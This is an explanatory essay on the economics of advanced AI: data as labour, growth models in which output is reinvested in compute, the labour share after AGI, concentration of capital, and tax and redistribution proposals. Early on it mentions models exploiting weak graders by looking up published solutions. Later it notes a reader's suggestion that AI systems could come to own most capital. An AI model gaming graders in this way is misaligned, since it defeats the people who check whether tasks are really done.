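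Models may also take over from the people who teach them. Some companies already use models to write rubrics, and Kourabi and Patel expect the quality of these rubrics to improve, though AI laboratories still mainly buy data made by people. A column in The Information suggests that the boom in data companies may soon pass because they have no lasting advantage over rivals. Mercor itself expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030, as it sells more testing and training to other businesses.

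The main reason to expect that people will still be needed is that models exploit weak graders. A model may search for a published solution or find another way to score well without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named this as a top concern, and preventing it takes many rounds of checking. That checking could occupy experts for years, but it doesn't require most of the population.

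The claim is far from true on present figures, since $17 billion is about 0.05% of US GDP. It could become true in a bleaker way if machines did all other work so cheaply that selling data became people's main source of earnings, even if it paid very little.

### Data as labour

Some researchers want people to be paid for the data they now give away. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies treat users' data as free, which gives people little reason to produce good data and concentrates the gains. The largest companies also have monopsony power, meaning they have so few rival buyers that they can keep the price of data down. The researchers propose competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" as counterweights. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, hope that producing data could provide income and meaning where many traditional occupations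 have disappeared.

Payments for data would be small at first. If OpenAI had paid out all of its $40 billion in annualised revenue to the world's roughly six billion internet users, each would have received about $7 a year. The payments could become substantial if AI accounted for a large part of national income, but people would then need a way to claim a share of it. Refusing to supply more data would give them little bargaining power, because developers already have copies of existing text and need new material from relatively few people.

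Payment alone doesn't give people bargaining power either, as the contractors whose client tripled the workforce discovered. Meta's employees weren't paid for their data but won a partial concession, perhaps because the company still needed them for other work.

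## Growth models in which output is reinvested in computing

Economists use growth models to study how large computing would become if machines could do most of the work that people do. That size can't be inferred from today's spending on data centres. The models track how an economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and what the investment produces. Models of AI centre on a loop in which output buys compute, the compute does work that raises output, and part of the gain buys more compute.

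Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and spends 10 of them on computing systems, which raise output to 104. If it again spends a tenth of its output, it buys 10.4 units of computing systems, and output grows by another 4% as long as the new systems add as much per unit as the old ones. Growth slows if each round of systems adds less per unit than the one before, and speeds up if each adds more.

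### A workforce that money can buy

In most growth models the loop fades, because an economy can buy machines and buildings but can't buy people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as

Y = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

where L is the number of workers, K is capital and A is productivity. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when the workforce grows by one per cent, and they set it at 0.7. Doubling the capital without adding workers therefore raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The next doubling costs twice as much and brings another 23%. In the end all investment goes on replacing what wears out, and growth has to come from a larger population or better technology.

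For most of history, higher output led to a larger population. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth gradually accelerated. Birth rates then fell in richer countries, and increases in output no longer produced more workers.

AI could restore the connection. If it could do any job a person can, L would include digital workers, meaning AI systems that each do as much work as one person. An economy could then double its workers as well as its machines, and output would double too. The loop would no longer weaken, even if technology did not improve.

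Growth could also accelerate, because digital workers could do research. Erdil and Besiroglu use a US estimate implying that productivity grows by 3.2% a year if research spending grows by 10% a year. Suppose that spending on research, workers and machines all grows by 10%, and that each 1% increase in workers and machines raises output by β%. Output then grows by (10β + 3.2)%, which is more than 10% if β is above 0.68. In that case, the economy can increase its investment by a larger percentage each year. Doubling an economy's workers and machines should roughly double its output, which would put β near 1, well above 0.68.

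Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if a year's world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. If AI can do all or most work, they put the probability of explosive growth this century between a third and two-thirds. Regulation is one of the obstacles they take seriously, although they think it would hold growth down only if countries kept cooperating.

### How much of output computing would take

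The simplest version of their model shows how large the investment share could be. Suppose the economy saves a fraction s of its output and invests it. A fraction f of the investment buys digital workers, at a cost of c each, and the rest buys ordinary capital. Leaving out wear for the moment, each year adds

new digital workers = s × f × Y / c

new capital = s × (1 − f) × Y

Once digital workers far outnumber people, the economy settles into steady growth, with output, digital workers and capital all growing at the same rate g. The amount added each year is then g times the amount that exists, so

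L = s × f × Y / (c × g)

K = s × (1 − f) × Y / g

Putting these into the formula for output and cancelling Y gives

g = A × s × f^a × (1 − f)^(1−a) / c^a

The split between computing and other capital affects growth only through f^a × (1 − f)^(1−a). The logarithm of this expression has a slope of a/f − (1 − a)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = a. Growth is therefore highest when a fraction a of investment goes to computing. A smaller share leaves too few digital workers to use the factories and vehicles, while a larger share leaves the digital workers with too little equipment.

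Computing then takes s × a of output. With a saving rate of 25% and a at 0.6, that is 15%.

| Saving rate | Computing's share of output, a = 0.6 | Computing's share of output, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 25% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Needed for computing to reach half | 83% | 71% |

So even if machines could do all the work, computing would take far less than half of output at ordinary saving rates. Its share of income could be much larger. If digital workers earned what they added to output, their owners would receive 60% of income. The owners would reinvest a quarter of that in computing, which is the same 15% of output.

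The growth rate depends heavily on the cost of a digital worker. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100 chip, and they put the cost of that much computing at about $15,000. At that price, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. But many jobs also involve physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of robots as an open question. If a digital worker with its robot cost $150,000, growth would be 6% instead of 30%, because growth is inversely proportional to the worker's cost raised to the power 0.7.

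They also assume that equipment loses far less than 30% of its value each year, while Epoch AI's later model uses about 30% for computing hardware and 6.5% for other capital. With those two rates, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 30% satisfies

(g + 0.30)^0.7 × (g + 0.065)^0.3 = 0.30

and grows by about 9%. That is still three times the recent world average, but it is well short of explosive. The best split remains f = a.

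Under the formula, an economy also has a strong reason to save more. If a is 0.7 and saving rises from 25% of output to 71%, the rate at which computing reaches half, consumption drops from 75 units to 29. Output then grows so fast that consumption is back at 75 in about a year, even with the higher rates of wear. This calculation leaves out construction delays and the shortages that already hold up data centres, but it shows why enormous investment can be optimal in models where the saving rate is chosen instead of fixed at today's level.

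### How GATE turns money into growth

*GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which output is reinvested in computing. Its three modules cover the development of AI, the automation of work and the wider economy. Erdil and Besiroglu helped to write the paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier argument.

The development module converts investment into effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how well software uses them. If a better program needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. The stock changes each year by

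C × g_S − δ × C + I × H × S

where C is effective compute, g_S is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ is the rate at which hardware loses value, I is investment in new hardware, H is the number of operations a dollar buys, and S is software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips that people buy from then on. The paper cites evidence that the compute needed for a given result halves every nine to 16 months. At that pace, effective compute would grow for a time even if nobody bought another chip, because software would improve faster than the hardware wore out.

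The module also assumes that the cost of adding hardware rises faster than the square of the speed at which the stock grows, to represent the time and specialised equipment that chip factories need. Research on chips and software has diminishing returns, and the efficiency of each has an upper limit.

The automation module links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation starts when the largest training run passes one threshold and finishes when the largest run reaches a higher one, and each tenfold increase between them adds the same share. If the thresholds were 10³⁰ and 10³⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks that people still had to do at the start. Extra inference can partly replace training. In the paper's example, using up to 100 times as much compute for each task extends a model's abilities as far as a tenfold larger training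 run would. Digital workers run on the compute that isn't used for training, and their number on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs.

In the economic module, digital workers and people perform tasks, and their work combines with capital to produce output. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner chooses the split that gives a typical household the most satisfaction from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. Productivity outside AI stays constant, so growth comes almost entirely from more workers and equipment.

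### What the model recommends

According to the announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, growth during automation is 2–20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, and most tasks become automatable within two decades. The model's planner moves money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres years before they add much to output.

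With the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against treating any of the model's numbers as precise predictions. It notes that the model lets disembodied AI replace people in every task, although many tasks would need robots. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth. It assumes from the outset that every task can be automated with enough compute, so its results aren't evidence that full automation will happen.

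In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, who also worked on GATE, put the best investment in 2025 higher, at $25 trillion or 24% of world output. They attribute this to the size of the world's wage bill, around $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much a year, bringing it forward by six months would repay $25 trillion. If it were ten years away and the planner discounted the future by 5% a year, the same spending would have to bring it forward by about ten months to pay for itself. The result depends on the planner being sure that full automation is possible and that more money makes it come sooner.

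In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praises the model's treatment of hardware, software and physical limits, and recommends it for an economics journal. He mainly disagrees with the idea of accumulating workers. He argues that companies start and stop copies of an AI model as they need them, and accumulate algorithms, software and specialised equipment instead.

Golub also wants the model to include taxes, subsidies and the difference between what is good for an investor and what is good for everyone. Companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, which gives them a reason to invest too little. But they don't bear all the harm if it leads to dangerous weapons or political instability, and firms racing for a monopoly may invest too much. So he doubts we can assume that AI research is underfunded.

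### Tasks that hold back the rest

A common objection to these models is that AI may do some tasks badly for a long time, and that those tasks will limit everything else. If software designs a drug in an hour but the trial takes five years, faster software would hardly make the drug available any sooner. Such bottleneck tasks, which the economists Jones and Tonetti call weak links, must expand or become ever more expensive if output is to keep growing. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), growth can remain limited even when automation is nearly complete.

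GATE includes this effect. It combines tasks by the formula

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where T_i is the amount of task i and T is the total labour input. The parameter ρ (rho) is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit the total. If machines do a share x of the tasks without any limit and people keep doing their old jobs, the labour input becomes (1 − x)^(1/ρ) times as large. If workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, it grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − x). The table uses GATE's default for ρ and the strongest bottlenecks that the model allows.

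| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Half | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 346 times | 1.6 times | 16 times |

The range is enormous, so the case for rapid growth before full automation depends on ρ and on how easily people change jobs. Even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, moving workers would help a great deal. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks. Each new machine frees a person to work on the remaining 10%, until everyone works there. At that point the labour input is ten times what people alone could supply, and adding more machines does not increase it further.

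*GATE* bases its default value of ρ on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. But ρ measures how easily one task replaces another, and the paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence on that. Golub adds that ρ probably won't stay constant, because AI that now helps experienced staff by doing routine work might later supervise or replace them. He thinks a changing ρ could alter many of the model's results.

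Potlogea and Ho reply that partial automation is enough for very fast growth over a wide range of model settings. In the default run, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, but AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks for growth to pass 30% a year. To slow growth in the model, they then assumed that investors doubt whether automation will ever pass 30% of tasks, that AI companies undervalue their research, and that no worker can change tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive near full automation.

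These results show that bottlenecks alone don't prevent an acceleration in GATE. They are less informative about the real economy, because the model's default run forecasts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. All versions also assume that AI will eventually do everything.

Bottlenecks affect computing's share of spending as well as growth. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, and do 100 times as much of each as people do of each remaining task. If ρ is −0.65 and prices reflect what each task adds, only about 5% of spending on labour tasks would go to the automated half. Cheaper machine work would take a smaller share of spending, as cheaper food does, at least until the bottleneck tasks were automated too.

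### Whether people run out of tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) trace the disagreement to whether human tasks have an upper limit of difficulty. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them and assume that the level machines can handle rises steadily. If there is no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines reach it in a finite time and can then perform every task a person can, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI).

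They simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The same fraction of remaining tasks each year, without end | Output and wages grow about as fast as in the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth about ten times as fast, and wages collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Similar, but sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks soon, then a long series of hard ones | Wages fall, then recover as investment catches up |

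The fourth case shows why a few dramatic years can be a poor guide to the future. A burst of automation makes workers plentiful relative to machines, and both wages and the need for new machines change greatly. Once the economy has built enough machines, workers become scarce again and their wages rise with output.

Many economists expect AI to create new tasks for people as it takes over old ones, and Golub criticises GATE for leaving this out. One possible example he gives is taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI model, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. If machines could do all of these, they could also do the new job. This answer is convincing about what machines could do, but it doesn't address whether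 people would prefer a human to do the job. Korinek and Suh also suggest that society might keep judges and priests human whatever machines can do, and that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

The model also gives a reason to expect any surge in computing investment to be temporary. Compute may earn very high returns while it is scarce. After enough investment, which could take a long time, its return falls to that of other capital, and investors no longer have a reason to prefer it. If another input, such as minerals, can't expand, growth eventually stops.

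### Why forecasts differ so much

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft survey, compares forecasts made up to the autumn of 2025. In most of them, AI adds between 0.1 and 3 percentage points to yearly growth. Yearly growth reaches about 18% in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, and 30% by 2035 in GATE.

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the lowest forecast. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. He starts from the 20% of US work that AI could affect and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of each of these tasks, so the total saving is 1.2% of labour costs, or about 0.7% of all costs.

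The calculation is reasonable for a technology whose abilities stay roughly as they were when he did the calculation. It has no feedback loop, because higher output doesn't fund AI that can do more tasks, whereas in GATE the planner can invest to raise the share of tasks that AI can do. The two forecasts therefore disagree mainly about how much automation investment can bring, and less about what a given amount of automation is worth. Evidence on how much it can bring would move the forecasts much closer together than better estimates of today's cost savings would.

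The people who build a model don't always believe its forecasts. Cunningham quotes Erdil, whom he calls GATE's lead author, as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter work out their scenarios for 2030 from what companies spend. In 2022 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion. If this spending only replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. The two economists expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. After replacements, that would leave them with about 2.7 times as much equipment. In the model, the most profitable amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so managers must believe that AI has made their sector about 2.7 times as productive.

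The economists then suppose that a further jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

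Wachter and Wachter set the probabilities at 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as estimates, so the table is not a forecast of a one-in-four chance of a singularity. The 2.7 is better supported, though it relies partly on their own guess at spending in 2027, for which none of the five companies had issued formal guidance.

Even in the singularity scenario, where AI produces 39% of output, investment settles at only about 7% of GDP. It settles at roughly 1.5% and 3.5% in the other two scenarios. Investment would be higher during a jump. If the jump came in 2029 and companies could build without delay, investment would reach $5.8 trillion that year, about 18% of the GDP that the economists project for 2027, and then fall back.

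AI's expected share of output by 2050 is 57% in the singularity scenario and about 20% in the moderate one. These figures are probably too high, because they are based on the output of the rest of the economy staying constant for a quarter of a century.

The companies may also be investing for reasons that don't depend on productivity. Wachter and Wachter note that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company builds as if it will win, and together they build too much. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of the two is employed by Point72, an investment firm.

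### The gap between the models and actual spending

The five companies' investment came to $381 billion in 2025, while GATE's default run called for about 65 times as much.

| Case | Investment in computing or AI |
|---|---|
| Simplest model, saving 25%, a = 0.6 | 15% of output |
| Potlogea and Ho, default run for 2025 | 24% of world output |
| Potlogea and Ho, with investor doubts and undervalued research | About 15% of world output |
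| Wachter and Wachter, singularity, after 2030 | About 7% of US GDP |
| The five companies, forecast for 2026 | 2.4% of US GDP, or about 0.7% of world output |

The gap is easy to explain for the simplest model, which describes an economy where AI can already do all work. Today, a company that buys more chips gets digital workers for only some tasks. GATE's figure is harder to explain because its planner starts with today's AI and invests in anticipation of what AI will later be able to do.

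Doubt about whether full automation is possible explains part of the difference. Potlogea and Ho find that allowing for undervalued research barely changes the initial investment, but adding an even chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks cuts it from 24% to about 15% of world output. Investors may also expect regulation, high taxes on AI profits, or expensive robots. Potlogea and Ho don't settle on a main cause and accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

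GATE omits companies, prices and interest rates. Its planner counts every gain in consumption and can direct the whole world's output, whereas a company counts only what its customers will pay, faces rivals that will push its prices down, and has to persuade lenders to wait for repayment. Investing $25 trillion would take most of a year's US output. Long before companies borrowed that much, interest rates would rise, making many projects unprofitable.

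Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do. The gap is at least as good a reason to distrust the model's figures, since the model was wrong by a factor of 65 about the first year it covered. The companies' spending plans for 2026 narrow the gap, but rising investment is a poor test of the model, because GATE predicts that investment will surge long before output does, and the same would happen in a bubble. Better evidence for the model would be AI taking over a growing share of tasks while the world economy grew much faster than 3% a year.

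## Who receives the income when computing can do all work

Most people live on what they earn from work, and that part of national income has been shrinking for decades. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* reports that the labour share in US businesses outside farming fell from 65.8% in 1947, when official records began, to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would still be about 40% in a hundred years. If machines could do all work, however, it could fall towards zero, and almost all income would go to the owners of the machines.

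### Adding people and compute together

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AGI arrived and the world kept adding compute. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. For each kind,

work done = work by people + compute used / α

where α (alpha) is the compute it takes to match one person. If no amount of compute can do the work, α is infinite. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, although some kinds may remain far too expensive to give to machines. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery, and work that seems to need a human touch. A system with the skills of the world's best therapists, available at any hour, might make up for not being human, but α would be very high.

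Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which can hold back growth, and supplementary work, which can't. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, literature and hospitality, can stay at the same level while output grows, without its price rising indefinitely.

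Compute ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one such task, their limited number would mean that the price of their work rose as the rest of the economy grew, until even a very expensive machine was worth using. Restrepo argues that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and its costs set their prices, so trade theory does not imply that people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively well.

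The rest of the proof is bookkeeping. A person who does a job with an α of 4 frees four units of compute for other work, so the economy is as well off as if it had four more units of compute. Adding everyone's contribution to the compute itself gives a single total, which the economy divides among tasks in the best way it can. Doubling the total doubles every kind of work and therefore doubles output, so

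output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of human skill)

where A is the output that each extra unit of compute adds. People save the most compute by doing whichever of their possible jobs has the highest α, and that α is their compute equivalent. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone add less than this, because otherwise it would pay to use machines instead.

### Why wages stay positive but stop rising

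An invented economy has ten people and two kinds of work, accounting and surgery. Output is the square root of the product of accounting and surgery, so both are bottlenecks. Everyone can do either job. Matching one person takes one unit of compute in accounting and four in surgery. Once the economy has 40 units of compute, all ten people work as surgeons, and output is (compute + 40) / 4.

| Compute | Output | Wage per person | Labour share |
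|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 1 | 0.4% |

No employer would pay a surgeon more than 1, because four units of compute can do the same work, and those units would add exactly 1 to output if used elsewhere. Competition among employers keeps the wage from falling below 1, because hiring a surgeon frees the four units for that other use. Adding more compute changes neither limit, so the wage stays at 1 while output grows more than a hundredfold, and compute's share of income approaches 100%.

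In the table, people earn twice as much as they did without machines. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But the proof covers workers as a group, so people with particular skills can still earn less than before.

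Better software can also reduce wages. If surgery alone became easier for machines, so that its α fell from 4 to 1, the wage would drop from 1 to 0.5, which is what people earned before machines existed. If machines instead needed half as much compute for both jobs, A would double and the wage would stay the same.

Wages can keep rising in Restrepo's extended model, where compute also does science, because better technology makes every worker and machine more productive. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, his equations imply that output would grow by about 30% and wages by about 10%. The labour share would still tend to zero, so it can vanish whether wages are stagnant or rising.

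### Eight billion people in FLOP/s

To show how small the labour share could become, Restrepo compares human brains with computers. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the lower figure, 8 billion people come to

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s

He estimates that all existing machines have a combined capacity of 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on a count for early 2023. The human total is 80,000 times larger, so machine capacity would have to double about 16 times to match it.

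The gap is smaller now. AI-focused data centres used about 175 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 20 gigawatts. If each H100 or equivalent chip draws 1.4 kilowatts in total, that would power about 14 million of them, with a combined speed of 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The true figure may be higher, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew at the same rate, it would double every nine months.

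| Estimate for one brain | 8 billion people | Doublings from 10²¹ | Doublings from 1.4 × 10²² | Time at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8 × 10²⁴ | 13 | 9 | 7 years |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 8 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 12.5 | 9 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 8 × 10²⁷ | 23 | 19 | 14 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the lowest estimate, 10¹⁵. Under the middle estimate, machines would match the human total in about 2035 if there were enough energy and chips. People's compute equivalent would then be half of the combined total, which would cap the labour share at 50%. Ten more doublings of machine compute, at nine months each, would lower the cap to 0.1% in less than eight years.

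These dates show how quickly exponential growth closes a gap, but they are weak evidence about wages. In the model, the cap on wages depends on how much compute software needs to do a person's job, which could be far more or far less than the brain uses. People also work only about a quarter of the hours that a chip can run, which brings the crossing point two doublings nearer. The cap applies only once AGI exists. Until then, a bottleneck task that machines can't do can keep wages high however many chips there are.

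The model also leaves out ordinary capital. In the simplest growth model, the owners of other capital still received 30% or 40% of income. The prediction that labour's share vanishes is therefore more secure than the prediction that all income goes to the owners of compute.

### Scarce materials, human tastes and the power of owners

In a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues doubt several of his assumptions, including that output can double whenever people and compute double. Rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth even if machines did all the work, and part of the income would then go to whoever owned the minerals. Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails in this case, because a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. He argues that the total of wages and returns on land would still rise, but wages alone could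 fall, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

Labour might also keep a share of income because people value some work for being done by a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. If people spent 10% of all income on human athletes, performers and carers, the labour share couldn't fall below 10%, however much compute there was. The labour share would therefore depend on how much of a growing income people spent this way. Output could grow without limit whether they spent a lot or a little, since machines would only need to do some sufficiently useful set of tasks.

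Compute may also stay too expensive to replace people. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer-vision tasks that machines could already do in 2024. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many of these tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of a given level of language-model performance has fallen much faster than that, but the price of the machinery that physical work requires may not. If the cost of automation fell slowly, investors might stop adding compute before it replaced most workers, contrary to Restrepo's assumption that compute keeps growing.

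Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers would start from partial automation. Thompson and colleagues point out that automating workers' most expert tasks has tended to lower their wages. They also question the model's assumption that people would receive what their work adds to output. If the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, they might be able to change the rules.

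### If physical work is harder to automate

Suppose that machines in the invented economy can do accounting but cannot do surgery, however much compute they have. With 1,000 units of compute, output is 100, the ten surgeons earn 5 each, and the labour share is 50%. The surgeons' wages keep rising as compute grows, because surgery is the bottleneck. Once robots can do surgery for four units of compute, output rises from 100 to 260 and the wage falls from 5 to 1.

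Restrepo expects sudden losses of this kind if automation depends on better software. If the amount of compute limits automation, wages change gradually, because machines take over a task only when doing so becomes worthwhile.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) analyse a similar case, in which people have to do some essential tasks and AI can do the rest. Workers move to the tasks that still need them and become well paid. In the long run, they share the income with the owners of physical capital, such as factories and computers, while the share paid for AI software falls towards zero. The economists suggest that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, but they expect manual workers to benefit only for a time.

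If AI can do all work, physical capital receives all the income in the model, and software's share again tends to zero. Software is easy to copy onto any available computer, so hardware is the scarce input. Companies that own chips and robots would then do better in the long run than companies that own AI models, although the AI models could be very profitable before hardware became the bottleneck.

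### Who owns the capital

A high capital share would matter less if everyone owned the same amount of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue that ownership would instead become more and more concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns.

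They think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. If hammers become plentiful, an extra hammer is worth less and the work of people who can use one is worth more. Saving by the rich therefore lowered the return on capital and raised wages. If robots can use the hammers, an extra hammer stays useful, and nothing stops the owners from growing richer relative to everyone else.

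Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which would gain little from automation. Companies not listed on a stock market held 19% of US corporate capital at the time of the essay, up from 8% in 2000, and ordinary savers can't easily invest in them.

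Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of the return while the other reinvests 50%. With a return of 5% a year, the first is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If the return is 20%, as it might be in a fast-growing automated economy, the first is eight times as rich.

Inheritance would become more important because people couldn't earn much through work. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to give their workers better machines and methods. Natural resources would help only a few poor countries, because such resources bring in about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of them.

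Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that firms have not found it easy to replace workers with capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms do this when relative prices change. Most estimates of it are well below 1, and inequality spirals only if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel agree that replacing workers has been hard in the past, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates. The estimates come from economies where machines couldn't do most jobs, so we can't infer from them what would happen if machines could.

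In *Dos Capital*, another reply to the essay, the blogger thezvi complains that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and can be false or even absurd. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises the response of Ben Thompson, a technology analyst. He points out that people found new work when farming needed fewer of them, and he thinks it contradictory to assume that AI takes over everything while property law stays the same.

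The argument from farming is weak here, because displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and the essay assumes that no such jobs remain. The objection about property is stronger, because the heirs of today's rich could own nearly everything only if courts and governments protected their claims through generations of rapid change.

AI systems might also become the owners. A reader's comment under the essay argues that they would have better information than human investors and would end up with almost all the capital. Growiec and colleagues include this possibility in their model. Inequality among people could then fall, because they would all be dividing a shrinking share of the economy.

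### Cash, shares or control

Anyone who wants to share the income more widely has to decide how to raise the money and what to give people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside the first decision and rank proposals by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people:

| Proposal | What people receive | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
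| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Only through their votes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns | Through the state as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Through shareholders' votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down equipment | Direct |

The last proposal is meant to show how far the idea could go. People whose work nobody needs can't gain bargaining power by striking, but they could gain it by switching off some of the machines.

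Trammell and Ho don't think people must own capital to be safe. Rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled, whose work brings in little or nothing. People who receive a cash income can also buy shares themselves. The case for giving them shares directly is that some would save too little, that large investors can get better returns, and that widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few.

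A cash payment has to rise as the economy grows, or it becomes trivial. Growiec and colleagues propose tying it to the income from capital, though they expect the owners of capital to lobby against such a rule. Shares grow with the economy automatically, but people would have to be barred from selling them, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

### Taxing spending, capital or compute

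Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption first. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, a consumption tax at a constant rate can collect part of the owners' income without discouraging investment. An owner with 100 units can spend them now, or invest them at a 20% return and spend 120 next year. The tax takes the same fraction either way, so an owner who waits can still buy 20% more. A 50% tax on the return would cut that gain to 10%.

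The two economists calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its current tax revenue. If the owners of compute in the hypothetical economy received 80 units and spent 70, this tax would collect 19 units from them. If they spent 10 and reinvested the other 70, it would collect less than 3. Consumption taxes therefore raise the least revenue when owners put the most resources into expanding computing.

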